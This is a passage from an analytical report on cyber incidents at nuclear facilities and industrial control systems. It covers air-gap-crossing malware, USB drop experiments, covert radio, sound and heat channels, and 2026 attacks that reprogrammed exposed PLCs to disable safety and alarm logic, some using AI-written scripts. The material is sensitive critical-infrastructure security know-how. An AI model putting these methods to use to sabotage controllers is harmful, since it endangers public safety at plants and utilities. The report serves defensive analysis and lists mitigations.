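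As its first repair, TVA disconnected the pump controllers from the network on Units 2 and 3. Unit 3 restarted without the connection, so the pumps evidently did not need it to run, and somebody had probably installed it for convenience. In a letter to Congress that July about the incident, the NRC (2007) said it was developing a rule requiring a cybersecurity program at every plant. That rule became section 73.54.

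At the Hatch plant in Georgia, a fault spread from the business network to a control system. Krebs (2008) reported in the Washington Post article *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* that a Southern Company engineer installed an update on a business network computer on March 7, 2008. The computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's primary control systems, and the update synchronized the data on both machines. When the office computer rebooted, it reset the data on the control system. By this account, the safety systems interpreted the missing data as a drop in cooling water and shut down Unit 2 for 48 hours.

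The plant's notification to the regulator, in the NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), describes a real fall in the reactor's water level, which is more serious than a false reading. Unit 2 was at full power when it lost its feedwater, the water that replaces what the reactor boils off. The reactor shut down automatically when the level reached 3 inches above the instruments' zero mark. Two backup systems started at 35 inches below zero and restored the level after it had fallen to about 60 inches below. The top of the fuel is about 150 inches below zero, so about 90 inches (2.3 meters) of water still covered it at the lowest point.

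The two accounts may both be correct. The control system may have reacted to the reset data by cutting off the feedwater, after which the safety systems responded correctly to a real shortage. But the plant filed its notification less than three hours after the shutdown, while it was still investigating the cause, so the link to the software update rests on Krebs's story and the company's statements to him.

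A company spokeswoman told Krebs that the emergency systems had performed as designed. According to the notification, they mostly did, but the flow from one of the two backup water systems began to oscillate, and operators had to take manual control of it. An attack with this result would probably not count as an "adverse impact" under the NRC's current definition. Still, every forced shutdown depends on equipment working and the crew acting correctly, and an attacker who could reliably cause shutdowns could put a plant through this repeatedly.

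The Southern Company spokeswoman said that technicians had already found the two-way link while investigating cyber vulnerabilities but had not yet corrected it. The engineer who installed the update did not know that the software would synchronize the two machines. Afterwards, the company physically removed all network connections between the affected servers.

### Thefts and break-ins at the office

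In December 2014 hackers began publishing files from Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, the company that runs South Korea's nuclear power plants. The files included reactor drawings and the personal details of about 10,000 employees. The hackers demanded that the company close three reactors by Christmas and threatened destruction if it did not. The reactors kept running, undamaged. In March 2015 South Korean prosecutors blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility. The prosecutors said the hackers had sent nearly 6,000 emails carrying destructive malware to the company's staff the previous December, but had damaged only a handful of computers.

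The company said that the stolen material was not critical and that its control systems were separate from outside networks. Both claims may be true, though a saboteur could still have learned something about the plants from the drawings. At least some of the files apparently came from people at partner companies.

A worm found in the same weeks is less famous than the hack but more relevant to air gaps. South Korea's energy minister told parliament that the low-risk worm had turned up on devices connected to some plants' control systems. He said workers had probably brought it in on unauthorized USB drives and that it had nothing to do with the hackers. Although nobody had aimed it at the plants, the worm got much closer to the controls than the hackers who threatened the reactors, who apparently reached only office systems.

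In October 2019, security researchers noticed that a sample of the spying malware Dtrack contained login details for the network of Kudankulam, a nuclear power plant in southern India. Kaspersky had linked Dtrack to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. A plant official first said that a cyberattack on the control system was "not possible" because it was a stand-alone system. A day later the national operator, the Nuclear Power Corporation of India, confirmed the infection. It said that India's cyber emergency team had reported the matter on September 4, and that the infected computer was on an internet-connected administrative network, separate from the critical internal one.

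The two Indian statements do not strictly contradict each other, since the first was about the control system and the second about the office network. But most readers would have taken the first as a denial that anything had happened.

The most recent officially confirmed case is from Poland. Reuters' *Poland says foiled cyberattack on nuclear centre may have come from Iran* reported on March 12, 2026, that the government had stopped an attempt to break into the National Centre for Nuclear Research in the preceding days. The digital affairs minister said the attack "may not have been on a huge scale". Help Net Security's *Hackers tried to breach Poland’s nuclear research centre* (2026) reported the centre's director as saying that no production, operations or research had been disrupted and that the MARIA research reactor was at full power. The attack targeted the centre's IT infrastructure,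 and defenders apparently stopped it there, so the case does not show how well the reactor's own controls are isolated.

Early technical signs pointed to Iran as the source of the attack, less than two weeks after the United States and Israel began airstrikes on that country. The Polish government warned that the signs might be deliberately misleading. An attacker can fairly easily route traffic through another country, so a first report of where an attack came from is less reliable than a report that it failed.

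Sellafield, the British site that stores and treats nuclear waste, is in the table because of its weak defenses rather than any proven attack. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls* (2024) reports that from 2019 to 2023 the company failed to meet its own approved plan for cybersecurity and for protecting sensitive nuclear information. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Sellafield Fined for Cybersecurity Failures at Nuclear Site*, the company pleaded guilty in June 2024 and had to pay £53,253 in costs on top of the fine. NucNet reports that 75 percent of Sellafield's servers were vulnerable to attack.

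The charges concerned office IT and nuclear information, not the equipment that handles the waste. Prolific North's *6-figure cybersecurity fine for Sellafield* notes that the company had recognized that a phishing attack or a malicious insider might cause key data to be lost or compromised. The regulator's senior director said the failings had long been known and had persisted despite its interventions.

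According to The Independent, the regulator did not find that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. In December 2023 the Guardian had reported that groups linked to Russia and China had broken into Sellafield's networks, and the company and the government replied that they had no evidence of a successful attack. The regulator's finding is some evidence against a break-in, because investigators had reason to look for one. It would be stronger evidence at a site with good security, since a company that neglects its defenses for four years may well have neglected the records that would reveal an intruder.

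### Infected drives at Gundremmingen

The clearest case outside Natanz of malware on a computer that its operator described as isolated occurred at Gundremmingen, a German power plant then run by RWE. In April 2016 RWE announced that staff had found several malicious programs on a computer in Unit B. The computer, which RWE had modernized in 2008, displayed data for the machine that moves fuel rods. Staff also found malware on 18 removable drives, mostly USB sticks, used with office computers.

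The malware included Conficker and Ramnit, which had infected huge numbers of ordinary computers worldwide. Both can spread on USB drives, so a drive probably carried them in, although RWE did not publish a full trace. Ramnit steals files and can give a remote attacker control of a computer with an internet connection. The computer at Gundremmingen had no such connection, so RWE said the infection posed no danger.

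RWE was probably right about this malware. It had crossed the air gap, but it had no payload for a fuel-handling machine and could not contact its operators to get one. It met only one of the four requirements, a way in, and did so by accident. Malware that carried its instructions with it, as Stuxnet did, would not have needed to contact its operators.

It is also unclear how long the malware had been there. Ramnit first appeared in 2010, so the infection could have been anywhere from days to almost six years old when staff found it. The plant's separation from the internet helped make the malware harmless, but it may also have helped it last by delaying security updates.

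### The hacktivist claims of 2026

In 2026, hacktivists (hackers who act for a political cause) claimed to have broken into nuclear sites in Israel and France. The table omits these claims because they rest on the groups' own statements, not on a regulator's report, a court case or an independent forensic study.

A group like this gains attention from a claim whether or not the claim is true, particularly during a war. The material it publishes is hard to interpret. A screenshot of a control panel may come from a different site, a training system or a heating unit in an office building. Genuine documents may be years old or stolen from a supplier, and they prove little more than that somebody got access to them. The hackers in the 2014 Korean case had genuine reactor drawings but did not carry out their threat to destroy the reactors.

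Israel says almost nothing about its nuclear sites, so it would probably stay silent whether a group's claim of a breach was true or false. It is sensible to leave such claims open until someone outside the group can check a detail that only an intruder could know, such as a change to equipment that the operator's records confirm.

### How malware and faults crossed over

In the confirmed cases, deliberate attackers got no further than a nuclear organization's office computers. The Korean hackers and the Kudankulam spies reached those computers, but the Polish centre says its attackers did not get in. No public evidence shows that any of them reached a control network. Four things reached the plant side by accident: Slammer at Davis-Besse, common malware at Gundremmingen, a worm on devices in South Korea and a synchronization signal at Hatch. None of the four is known to have changed a controller's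 program.

Office breaches are almost certainly much more common than the table suggests. Companies get malicious emails daily, and an infected laptop in a utility's accounts department seldom makes the news as a nuclear incident. Control-network incidents are rarer, and each one tends to be reported.

The routes across were ordinary: a contractor's line at Davis-Besse, a link between two servers at Hatch, and most likely a USB drive at Gundremmingen and in South Korea. FirstEnergy's IT staff had the NRC's order to look for bypass connections, and Southern Company's technicians had found the two-way link at Hatch, though people sometimes call such links "undocumented" or "unknown". The information had not reached the person who needed it, or nobody had acted on it in time.

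Defenders can fix some of these weaknesses easily. A company can find a leased line or a cable between two servers by looking, and can remove it in an afternoon. Removable media are harder to secure because a plant needs them, and no single repair will end the risk.

Accidents are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, however. Slammer was not aimed at Davis-Besse, and the malware at Gundremmingen was not designed to act on fuel-handling equipment. If untargeted malware can get that far, a skilled attacker who targets one plant and can recruit or trick someone to carry malware inside should be able to get at least as far. The attacker would still need knowledge of the plant and a payload, and the accidental cases provide no evidence about either.

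### What the public record leaves out

The Davis-Besse case became public only after a long delay. The worm struck in January 2003, and a plant spokesman confirmed it on August 20, according to CBS News. Poulsen (2003), in *US warns nuke plants of worm threat*, notes that the NRC's notice was its first public acknowledgement of the incident, and that SecurityFocus had broken the story the month before. The NRC told CBS News that it published its advice so late because FirstEnergy had only recently acknowledged the disruption. CBS News puts the delay at nearly nine months, but the dates give about seven. The delay occurred even though the event was fairly harmless, the plant wasn't running, and the US nuclear regulator publishes a great deal, so an embarrassing event in a more secretive country might never become public.

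American cases therefore take up more of the record than they should. The NRC publishes plants' event notifications, which is why the detail about Hatch's water level is known. For Kudankulam, there is a short statement from the operator and the work of outside researchers. Chatham House warned in its 2015 report that the infrequent disclosure of incidents makes the extent of the problem hard to judge and may lead people in the industry to believe that there are few incidents.

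Conspicuous incidents are also more likely to be recorded. A reactor that stops unexpectedly leaves traces in the electricity supply and the regulator's files, and dozens of people know about it. Malware that copies drawings, or waits on a workstation for a condition that never occurs, leaves no such traces. Companies also tend to watch their isolated networks less closely than their office networks. Few infections of control networks are known, partly because the networks are isolated and partly because people look there less. Infections that cause visible harm are probably rare, but it is much less certain that quiet ones are, since Gundremmingen's may have lasted years and the first version of Stuxnet went unrecognized for more than five.

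Claims that systems were isolated need particular caution, because they nearly always come from the operator. In South Korea, Germany and India, the company or the government said the important systems were separate, and outsiders have published no test of those statements. Operators in the American cases were wrong about similar protections. Staff at Davis-Besse thought a firewall protected their network until the worm got in. At Hatch, the company didn't know that its office and control systems were communicating until technicians investigated. An operator's statement carries more weight if it follows an investigation, as the Indian one did, than if it only describes how the network is supposed to be connected.

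The three American cases also predate section 73.54, which took effect in 2009. US plants have since isolated their most important computers, according to the NRC's Inspector General, so a consultant's connection to the corporate network should no longer provide a route to a safety display. Davis-Besse and Hatch are therefore weak evidence about American reactors today. They may be better evidence about plants elsewhere that still depend on firewalls, and about the new reactors that designers want to operate remotely.

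## Malware and experiments that test air gaps

Spies have deliberately carried malware across air gaps for about twenty years, nearly always on USB drives and nearly always to steal documents. Unlike the accidental infections at Gundremmingen and in South Korea, their tools are evidence of what a determined attacker can do. Researchers have also run experiments. One team left USB drives around a university to see who would plug them in, and another has spent years getting data in and out of isolated computers by radio, sound and heat.

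### Malware built for isolated networks

The best-known early case is agent.btz, a worm that got into US military networks in 2008. According to slides by the Israeli researcher Mordechai Guri (2018), somebody left an infected USB drive in the parking lot of an American base in the Middle East, and somebody plugged it into a laptop on US Central Command's network. The worm spread from there to classified and unclassified networks, and the Pentagon spent nearly a year removing it. Mirsky, Guri and Elovici write in *HVACKer* (2017) that it reportedly did no damage. The parking lot account is uncertain, because it is hard to tell afterwards whether an attacker planted the drive or a soldier infected it on his own computer.

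The Slovak antivirus company ESET (2021) reviewed every publicly known toolkit for spying on isolated networks and counted 17, four of which became public in the first half of 2020. SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage* lists all 17, including agent.btz and Stuxnet. ESET knows three of the toolkits only from leaked documents and has never had copies to examine.

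All 17 used USB drives to carry data across the gap, attacked Windows computers, and did some kind of spying. The finding about spying partly follows from how ESET chose its cases. It counted only malware with a hidden offline channel that carried data at least outward, from the isolated computer to the attacker. This would have excluded sabotage malware that sent no data back. Stuxnet counts as spying because it also collected information about engineering projects. The selection doesn't explain the finding about USB drives, since a toolkit that used sound or radio would also have met ESET's criteria.

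Most of the toolkits needed no accomplice. The attackers first infected an ordinary internet-connected computer in the target organization, often by email. When somebody plugged a USB drive into that computer, the malware copied itself onto the drive. When that person later used the drive on an isolated computer, the malware either started by itself, through a flaw in Windows, or tricked the person into opening it. It then hid stolen data on the drive, and the next time the drive was plugged into the connected computer, the malware there sent the data to the attackers. A few toolkits used no connected computer. ESET writes that in those cases everything indicates that an operator or collaborator on the spot prepared the drive and collected the results.

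In most of these campaigns, nobody working for the attackers had to go near the isolated computer, because the victims' own staff carried the malware in and the documents out during their normal work. This is probably the most important fact in the review for judging attackers who have only software, since they may not need to recruit anyone.

About half of the toolkits could only send data out, so once the malware was inside, its operators could not give it new orders or correct a mistake. The rest could also carry commands in, though most of these accepted only a few, such as stealing files that match a pattern or running a program from the drive. The command to run a program gives attackers broad power, because they can write any program they choose.

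A group called GoldenJackal used such a two-way link. ESET reported in 2024 that the group had spied on a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus from 2019, and on a government body in a European Union country from May 2022 to March 2024, with a different set of tools for each. In the embassy attack, a USB drive carried a description of the isolated computer back to a connected one, which passed it to the attackers' server. The server sent back programs, and the isolated computer ran them when the drive returned. Each exchange was slow because it depended on staff carrying the drive there and back, but the attackers could learn what they had infected before deciding what to send. Stuxnet's developers could get a corrected file carried in, but they often had no report to base it on.

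ESET never found out how GoldenJackal first got into either organization. It also did not see the component that must have copied files from the isolated computer onto the drive, so part of this sequence is inference. The company has not linked the group to a country. It considers two such toolsets from one group in five years unusual, because breaking into an isolated network takes far more resources than breaking into a connected one.

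Attackers still use removable drives to reach air-gapped systems. SecurityWeek's *North Korean APT Targets Air-Gapped Systems in Recent Campaign* reports that the North Korean group APT37 began a campaign known as Ruby Jumper in December 2025, in which malware used the drives as two-way relays. VPNCentral's *North Korean APT37 Ruby Jumper Campaign Targets Air-Gapped Systems* adds that the campaign targeted Arabic speakers and that the first infections came from files posing as documents about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

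Some cases that sound similar did not involve an air gap. ThaiCERT's *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026) describes intruders who stayed for up to ten years in networks with no direct internet connection, including some in critical infrastructure. They got in through internet-facing systems that could reach those networks, so they crossed a boundary between connected networks. *AIR-FI* (Guri, 2020), a paper on radio leakage, mentions the Kudankulam attack in a passage about infected air-gapped networks, but the plant's operator said the infected computer was on an internet-connected office network.

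The reported targets were mainly governments, diplomats and armed forces. One of the 17 toolkits, for example, targeted isolated military networks in Taiwan and the Philippines, according to Trend Micro's *Tropic Trooper's USBferry Targets Air-Gapped Networks*. *PIXHELL Attack* (Guri, 2024), however, cites a 2023 report that a group with suspected links to China had tried to take data from isolated systems at industrial organizations in Eastern Europe.

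Malware like this could give attackers a way into a nuclear plant's systems and help them learn how the plant works, because the drawings and PLC programs on an engineering workstation are files that can be stolen. It is weak evidence about the other two requirements, because Stuxnet is the only one of the 17 known to have had a payload that damaged equipment, and stealing documents does not trigger safety systems.

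The 17 toolkits are also only the ones that somebody noticed, and the real number is almost certainly higher. Antivirus companies learn of new malware largely from reports their products send back, and ESET points out that an isolated computer sends none. SecurityWeek notes that a sample of one toolkit, USBStealer, dates from 2005, but nobody described it publicly until 2014. An attack with an inside accomplice would be especially easy to miss, since it need not leave anything on a connected computer.

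### Drives left on a campus

If the parking-lot story is true, agent.btz got in because somebody plugged in a drive they had found. Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*, measured how often people do this. In April 2015 they dropped 297 USB drives at 30 places around the University of Illinois, including classrooms, hallways, sidewalks and parking lots. Some drives had no label. Others had keys attached, a return address, or a label promising confidential material or exam solutions. The files were web pages that loaded an image from the researchers' server, so the team could detect when a file was opened without having to run a program on the finder's computer.

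People took 290 of the drives (98 percent) and opened files on 135 (45 percent). The share plugged in lies between those two figures, because a finder may have connected a drive without opening anything. It is probably much closer to 45 percent, since the 98 percent includes any drive that a cleaner threw away or a student handed in. Someone first opened a file within six minutes of the drop, and the median time to opening was 6.9 hours.

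The labels made little difference. Finders opened files on half of the drives marked as confidential or as exam solutions, and on 45 percent of the unlabeled ones. The rate was 29 percent for drives with a return address, perhaps because the finder had another way to reach the owner. With about 60 drives of each kind, though, a difference that large from the unlabeled drives would occur by chance about one time in ten. Of the finders who answered a survey, 68 percent said they had wanted to find the owner, and 68 percent had taken no precautions. Nearly half of the people who opened personal drives opened the vacation photos first, although the drives also held a résumé that would have named the owner.

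These rates should be lower at a nuclear plant than on a campus. A stranger can't easily get past a plant's gates, so he would have to leave his drives in the parking lot or in town. Plant staff are trained in the rules about removable media and can lose their jobs for ignoring them. A found drive also wouldn't work on a workstation that has blocked ports or that, like Urenco's, accepts only approved and encrypted drives. If somebody had opened one of the experiment's drives on an air-gapped machine, it would have counted as unopened, because the image loaded only over an internet connection.

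A found drive can help an attacker even if nobody plugs it into an isolated computer. An employee who tries it in the office may infect a connected machine, which is where most of the toolkits ESET studied start. Careful staff also offer less protection when an attacker can leave many drives. Suppose, hypothetically, that plant workers would open only 1 found drive in 100. If each finder decides independently, an attacker who leaves 20 drives has about an 18 percent chance that somebody opens at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰). The real chance might be lower, because the first worker to report a drive would put the others on guard.

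Nobody has published a similar experiment at a nuclear site, but the infected drives at Gundremmingen and in South Korea suggest that nuclear workers can make the same kind of mistake. The campus study is good evidence that ordinary people plug in strange drives, which is the first step toward the second requirement, a way in. It does not test the rest of that requirement or any of the other three.

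### Sending data by radio, sound and heat

A covert channel passes data through something not meant for communication. Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University have demonstrated many such channels, using fan noise, hard-drive lights, power lines and other by-products of a working computer.

AIR-FI uses the radio waves that a computer's memory gives off. Malware can vary the memory's activity to send ones and zeros in the frequency band used by Wi-Fi, even from a computer without Wi-Fi hardware. Guri sent 100 bits per second to a software-controlled radio receiver about 2 meters away, with an error rate of up to about 9 percent. The signal from one computer, whose memory he had set to run faster than its rated speed, reached 8 meters. An ordinary Wi-Fi adapter could also pick up the signals, at 1 to 16 bits per second.

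PIXHELL is meant for computers whose owners have removed the loudspeakers to prevent leaks by sound. Parts inside a screen make a faint noise that changes with the picture, so malware can send data by displaying certain patterns. Guri tested rates of 5 to 20 bits per second and reports that the method works at about 2 meters, with a phone or laptop as the receiver. But anyone looking at the screen can see the patterns. Dimming them makes them harder to notice but weakens the sound, so an attacker would probably wait until everyone had gone home.

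HVACKer works in the other direction, sending commands into the isolated computer. Mirsky and colleagues used an air conditioner to vary the temperature of a small office between 23 and 26 °C, and a PC 3 meters away detected the changes with a sensor on its motherboard. The transmission rate was 40 bits per hour. (The paper's introduction mistakenly gives the rate as bits per second at one point.) A real attacker would first need to break into a building's internet-connected air-conditioning system.

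| Channel | Direction | Distance | Rate | Time for a 128-bit key | Time for a 1-megabyte file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-FI, software radio | Out | About 2 m; 8 m in one case | 100 bits/s | 1.3 seconds | 22 hours |
| AIR-FI, Wi-Fi adapter | Out | About 2 to 8 m | 1 to 16 bits/s | 8 seconds to 2 minutes | 6 to 93 days |
| PIXHELL | Out | About 2 m | 5 to 20 bits/s | 6 to 26 seconds | 5 to 19 days |
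| HVACKer | In | 3 m | 40 bits/hour | 3.2 hours | 23 years |

The times are calculated from the rates alone, without allowing for errors or the extra bits that mark the start of a message. These channels are too slow for stealing a plant's drawings. They could leak a password or an encryption key, but a password is of little use by itself if no outsider can reach the computer.

Short messages could be more useful to a saboteur. A few bits sent out would be enough to report that the payload was in place or what a sensor was reading, and a few bits sent in could trigger the payload. In the message format that Mirsky and colleagues propose, the shortest command takes about 7 bits, or ten and a half minutes at their transmission rate. Stuxnet's operators couldn't reach it, so its code had to determine when to act. With a channel like HVACKer, they could have chosen when to start the attack.

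That would ease the third requirement, a payload that works on site, but only a little. The malware could carry out only the tasks its developers had built in, so they would still need to know the equipment beforehand. They also wouldn't know whether the malware had received the order, since it can't reply through the air conditioner. Plants have some simple defenses. Mirsky and colleagues note that server rooms stay at a nearly constant temperature, so regular swings would stand out, and that disconnecting the air conditioning from the internet closes this route. Banning phones and laptops near isolated computers removes most of the receivers that AIR-FI and PIXHELL need.

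A bigger limitation is that all three experiments begin with malware already on the isolated computer. Guri writes in his slides, "We assume that an attacker already has a foothold". The air conditioner can send a command only because a program on the PC monitors the temperature and decodes the changes. The two outward channels also need a second infected device within a few meters, which the attacker must also get into the building.

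### Why the way in is still by hand

ESET found no case, actual or suspected, in which any of the 17 toolkits used a covert channel of the kind Guri studies. It mentions alleged sightings elsewhere, but none with a public, peer-reviewed analysis. The company therefore wants defenders to deal with USB drives before covert channels that use radio or heat. Guri replies, in effect, that secure sites may forbid or restrict external media, and that attackers there might use covert channels to get data out.

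ESET has the better case for most plants. If malware came in on a drive that staff use regularly, the same drive can usually take data out. It can also carry gigabytes, which would take years to send even at AIR-FI's fastest rate. Attackers therefore have little reason to use a covert channel. Guri's argument is stronger where malware arrives once, perhaps in a supplier's product, and no drive comes back out. ESET's negative finding is also somewhat weaker than it sounds, because a signal in the air leaves less for an antivirus company to find than a file on a drive does.

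Neither side claims that a signal can put malware on a clean, isolated computer, so somebody still has to carry it in. Plants can make this harder. ESET's suggestions, listed by SecurityWeek, include disabling USB ports on isolated computers, cleaning every drive before plugging it in, and preventing programs from running directly off a drive.

Another suggestion is to keep the isolated computers updated. More than three-quarters of the toolkits relied on malicious shortcut files or on the Windows feature that starts programs automatically from a drive. By ESET's count, Microsoft fixed more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcuts over a decade. But those fixes, too, have to be carried to an air-gapped computer by hand.

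## Attacks on industrial controllers reachable over a network

Attackers who can reach a controller over a network do not need anyone to carry a drive into the site. In 2026, attackers used network access to disrupt equipment at hundreds of sites. The known victims include water utilities, supermarkets and small power generators, but no nuclear sites. The victims are still a useful comparison because they use the same general kind of controller as Natanz did, but without an air gap.

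The most alarming earlier case is Triton, malware that intruders installed in 2017 on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They moved from the company's office network into the plant's control network and reached the workstation engineers used to program the safety system. The plant had left the controllers' key switches in the position that allows reprogramming. A mistake in the attack then tripped the controllers, which shut the plant down as designed, and the investigation uncovered the malware. Attackers can therefore reach a safety system over a network if it runs on software and is connected to the rest of the plant. Triton is also some evidence for fail-safe design, since the attackers' error stopped the process instead of leaving it unprotected.

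### Reprogramming from rented servers

The most detailed official account of the recent attacks is *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which the FBI and six other US agencies published as advisory AA26-097A on April 7 and updated on July 22. The agencies judge that a group linked to Iran has been disrupting PLCs at water, energy and government sites since at least March. They also judge that the group's attacks have escalated, probably because of Iran's hostilities with the United States and Israel.

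The attackers rented servers, ran the manufacturers' programming software on them, and connected over the internet to PLCs. The owners had configured these PLCs badly, so the attackers did not need a secret flaw. They copied the project files, which hold a controller's program and settings, and altered or deleted parts of the programs. At one American site they loaded a version that still ran the equipment but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. Changes like these disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so a process could become unsafe without warning to the operators. The attackers also falsified data on control-room screens.

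Stuxnet did much the same at Natanz, but these attackers had far less work to do. Stuxnet's developers had to obtain the plant's design, while these attackers could copy a plant's program from its controller. The internet connection let them get in and communicate with the controller during the attack. The remaining requirement, causing an effect that safety systems do not stop, may still have been difficult to meet. Disabling an alarm inside a PLC does not disable a separate hardwired trip, and a PLC's program shows when a valve opens but not how much pressure the pipe behind it can take. The agencies report operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases, but no destroyed equipment.

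The first immediate step they recommend to operators is disconnecting PLCs from the public internet. They also advise turning the key switch to "run", but only after checking the program, because the switch locks in whatever program the controller is running, including an attacker's version.

### Water, power and refrigeration

The attacks on American water utilities in July were cruder. A coordinated attack on July 26 and 27 hit more than 30 municipal systems in Minnesota and forced one treatment plant offline for a few hours, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026). The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) soon had reports from at least seven states. *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* (Turan, 2026) describes how the attackers changed the passwords and network addresses of PLCs made by Rockwell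 Automation, which cut off the operators' monitoring and control. The effects included flooding and a loss of water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. Some utilities told customers to boil their water and ran their equipment by hand.

An attacker can lock operators out of a controller with almost no knowledge of the plant behind it, and with little effort per victim if the controllers are easy to find. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, said that attackers had targeted more than 100 exposed water systems in July. SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* reports that the typical target was a programmable logic controller (PLC) connected directly to a cellular modem.

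It is not settled who did this. The FBI and EPA did not name a culprit in their notice. Two groups linked to Iran claimed the Minnesota attack, and US officials reportedly suspected Iran, but investigators were also considering whether the attackers had disguised their identity.

A small British power plant went offline for four days in the same month. The Telegraph first reported the outage in August, citing unnamed sources who blamed Iranian hackers. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) reports that the energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed a cyber incident at a "small-scale energy generator", which he did not name. The incident had no noticeable effect on the national power supply.

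The government has not disclosed whether the attackers reached the plant's control systems. ITPro's *Iran power plant closure is a warning to all businesses* notes that the operator may have disconnected the plant only as a precaution while staff dealt with an intrusion elsewhere. In that case, nobody attacked a controller, and the plant was offline for four days because the operator was being cautious.

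Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, an industrial security company, gave ITPro a fuller account. He said that, "if current reporting is correct", the attackers used AI-generated scripts to find an exposed PLC, as he believes they did at the American utilities. He called the site a peaker plant, which runs when demand is high, but told Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, that the type of plant and the devices involved were unknown. By November, The National was blaming the Iranian military unit Shahid Kaveh without qualification in *Trail of Iran’s fridge hackers traced to US equipment* (2026), although the government statement it quotes does not name an attacker. The British case is too poorly documented to support any conclusion about AI or air gaps.

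In October, hackers took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 shops in France and turned up the temperature in the middle of the night, according to MTPR's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026). ITPro's *France blames Iran for fridge attacks* reports that they used a known flaw in internet-connected equipment and drove some temperatures above 50 °C. The attacks caused at least 15 fires. France blamed Shahid Kaveh, which US agencies consider the same group as CyberAv3ngers, one of the two groups that claimed the Minnesota attack. Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026) reports that the same hackers also targeted Schneider Electric equipment at several small hydroelectric sites, causing moderate disruption.

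The French attack fits Langner's point that Stuxnet's imitators could attack standard equipment. It did physical damage, but a freezer is about the easiest process to sabotage, because anyone can guess what heating it will do. The shops also seem to have had little that could stop a controller once someone had set it to heat. In November, five US agencies told owners of such systems to take the controllers off the internet as a first step. Help Net Security's *US agencies warn attackers are targeting refrigeration systems* (2026) also lists their advice to set temperature limits on the devices downstream of the controller, which is the same idea behind a reactor's separate trip.

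### A private network is still a network

A controller can be off the public internet and still have no air gap. On December 29, 2025, attackers hit 30 renewable energy sites, a large heat and power plant, and a manufacturer in Poland. CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident-response teams, describes the destructive activity at the renewable sites and two wipers (programs that destroy data) in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. The attackers disabled communications and remote control at many of the sites, but electricity generation and heat supply continued, according to Digital Watch's *CERT Polska reports coordinated cyber sabotage targeting Poland’s energy infrastructure*.

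CERT Polska's later *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes an attack on a second heat-and-power plant. The intruders were active at a wind farm, moved from there over a private mobile network to the plant's own network, explored it and then took disruptive actions at the plant.

A private mobile network keeps a company's devices apart from ordinary internet traffic. In the July update to AA26-097A, the US agencies list it among the isolated designs that utilities should consider for their cellular modems. Such a network should keep out a stranger who is scanning the internet for exposed PLCs, but in the Polish case it did not stop an intruder who had already broken into another site on the same network. That case is therefore probably a better warning than the American water attacks for companies that want to run many small reactors from one center.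 Those companies are unlikely to put a reactor's controls on the open internet, but they may well link their sites to each other.

Analysts agree that the attackers were Russian but disagree about which group was responsible. CyberMaterial's *Cyberattacks Disrupt Polish Energy* names Static Tundra, which has ties to Russian intelligence, while ESET blames Sandworm with moderate confidence, according to Poland Insight (2026).

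### What AI added

US agencies first gave a detailed description of AI-written attack tools for these controllers in the NSA's *Defending an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (advisory AA26-231A, August 19, 2026). The attackers use public scanning services to find Siemens PLCs that are exposed to the internet or poorly separated from other networks. They then use AI to write scripts that look like ordinary monitoring tools but can read and change a controller's memory and program. The scripts draw on public information and exploit known flaws and weak passwords. The agencies write that this use of AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working attack tools.

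The targets include the S7-300 family, which Stuxnet attacked with its speed routine, and the S7-400 family, which it attacked with its pressure routine. The agencies' list also includes safety versions of a newer family, the S7-1500. The overlap with Stuxnet gives limited cause for alarm, because the list covers nearly the whole S7 line and the hard part of Stuxnet was understanding centrifuges. But it shows a risk of keeping equipment in service for decades, since attackers' tools improve while the controller stays the same.

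Keeping PLCs off the internet is third among the advisory's seven top mitigations, after taking an inventory and installing security fixes. The agencies warn that plants relying on outside contractors may not realize their controllers are exposed. They also recommend one-way gateways, such as data diodes, for some links.

The agencies have not named the attackers. They judge that the activity so far is reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption, and they report no damage from it. AA26-097A does report disruption, but it does not mention AI, and the only Siemens family it names is the S7-1200. Press coverage tends to combine these campaigns. Sabin, for example, presents the AI-generated script and the water attacks as parts of one wave, but the script targeted Siemens controllers and the FBI's notice about the water attacks names Rockwell controllers.

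Too little has been published to tell how much AI contributed to any of the damage. CyberAv3ngers compromised at least 75 American devices in a campaign that began in November 2023, and the FBI's account of it does not mention AI. Since then, the hackers have had more practice, hostilities with the United States and Israel have given Iran more reason to attack, and AI tools have improved. Any of these could help explain the increase in attacks in 2026, but the public record doesn't show how much each contributed.

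The experts Sabin interviewed think that AI has not fundamentally changed how hackers break in. Mueller told her that attackers might once have had to buy a device or study its manuals before targeting it, and that AI shortens this work. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA similarly said in November that AI agents that automate parts of an intrusion add speed and scale but do not change hackers' techniques or the flaws they target. This is reassuring only for owners who have already fixed the known flaws. Owners who were safe mainly because few people knew how to attack their equipment have lost much of that protection.

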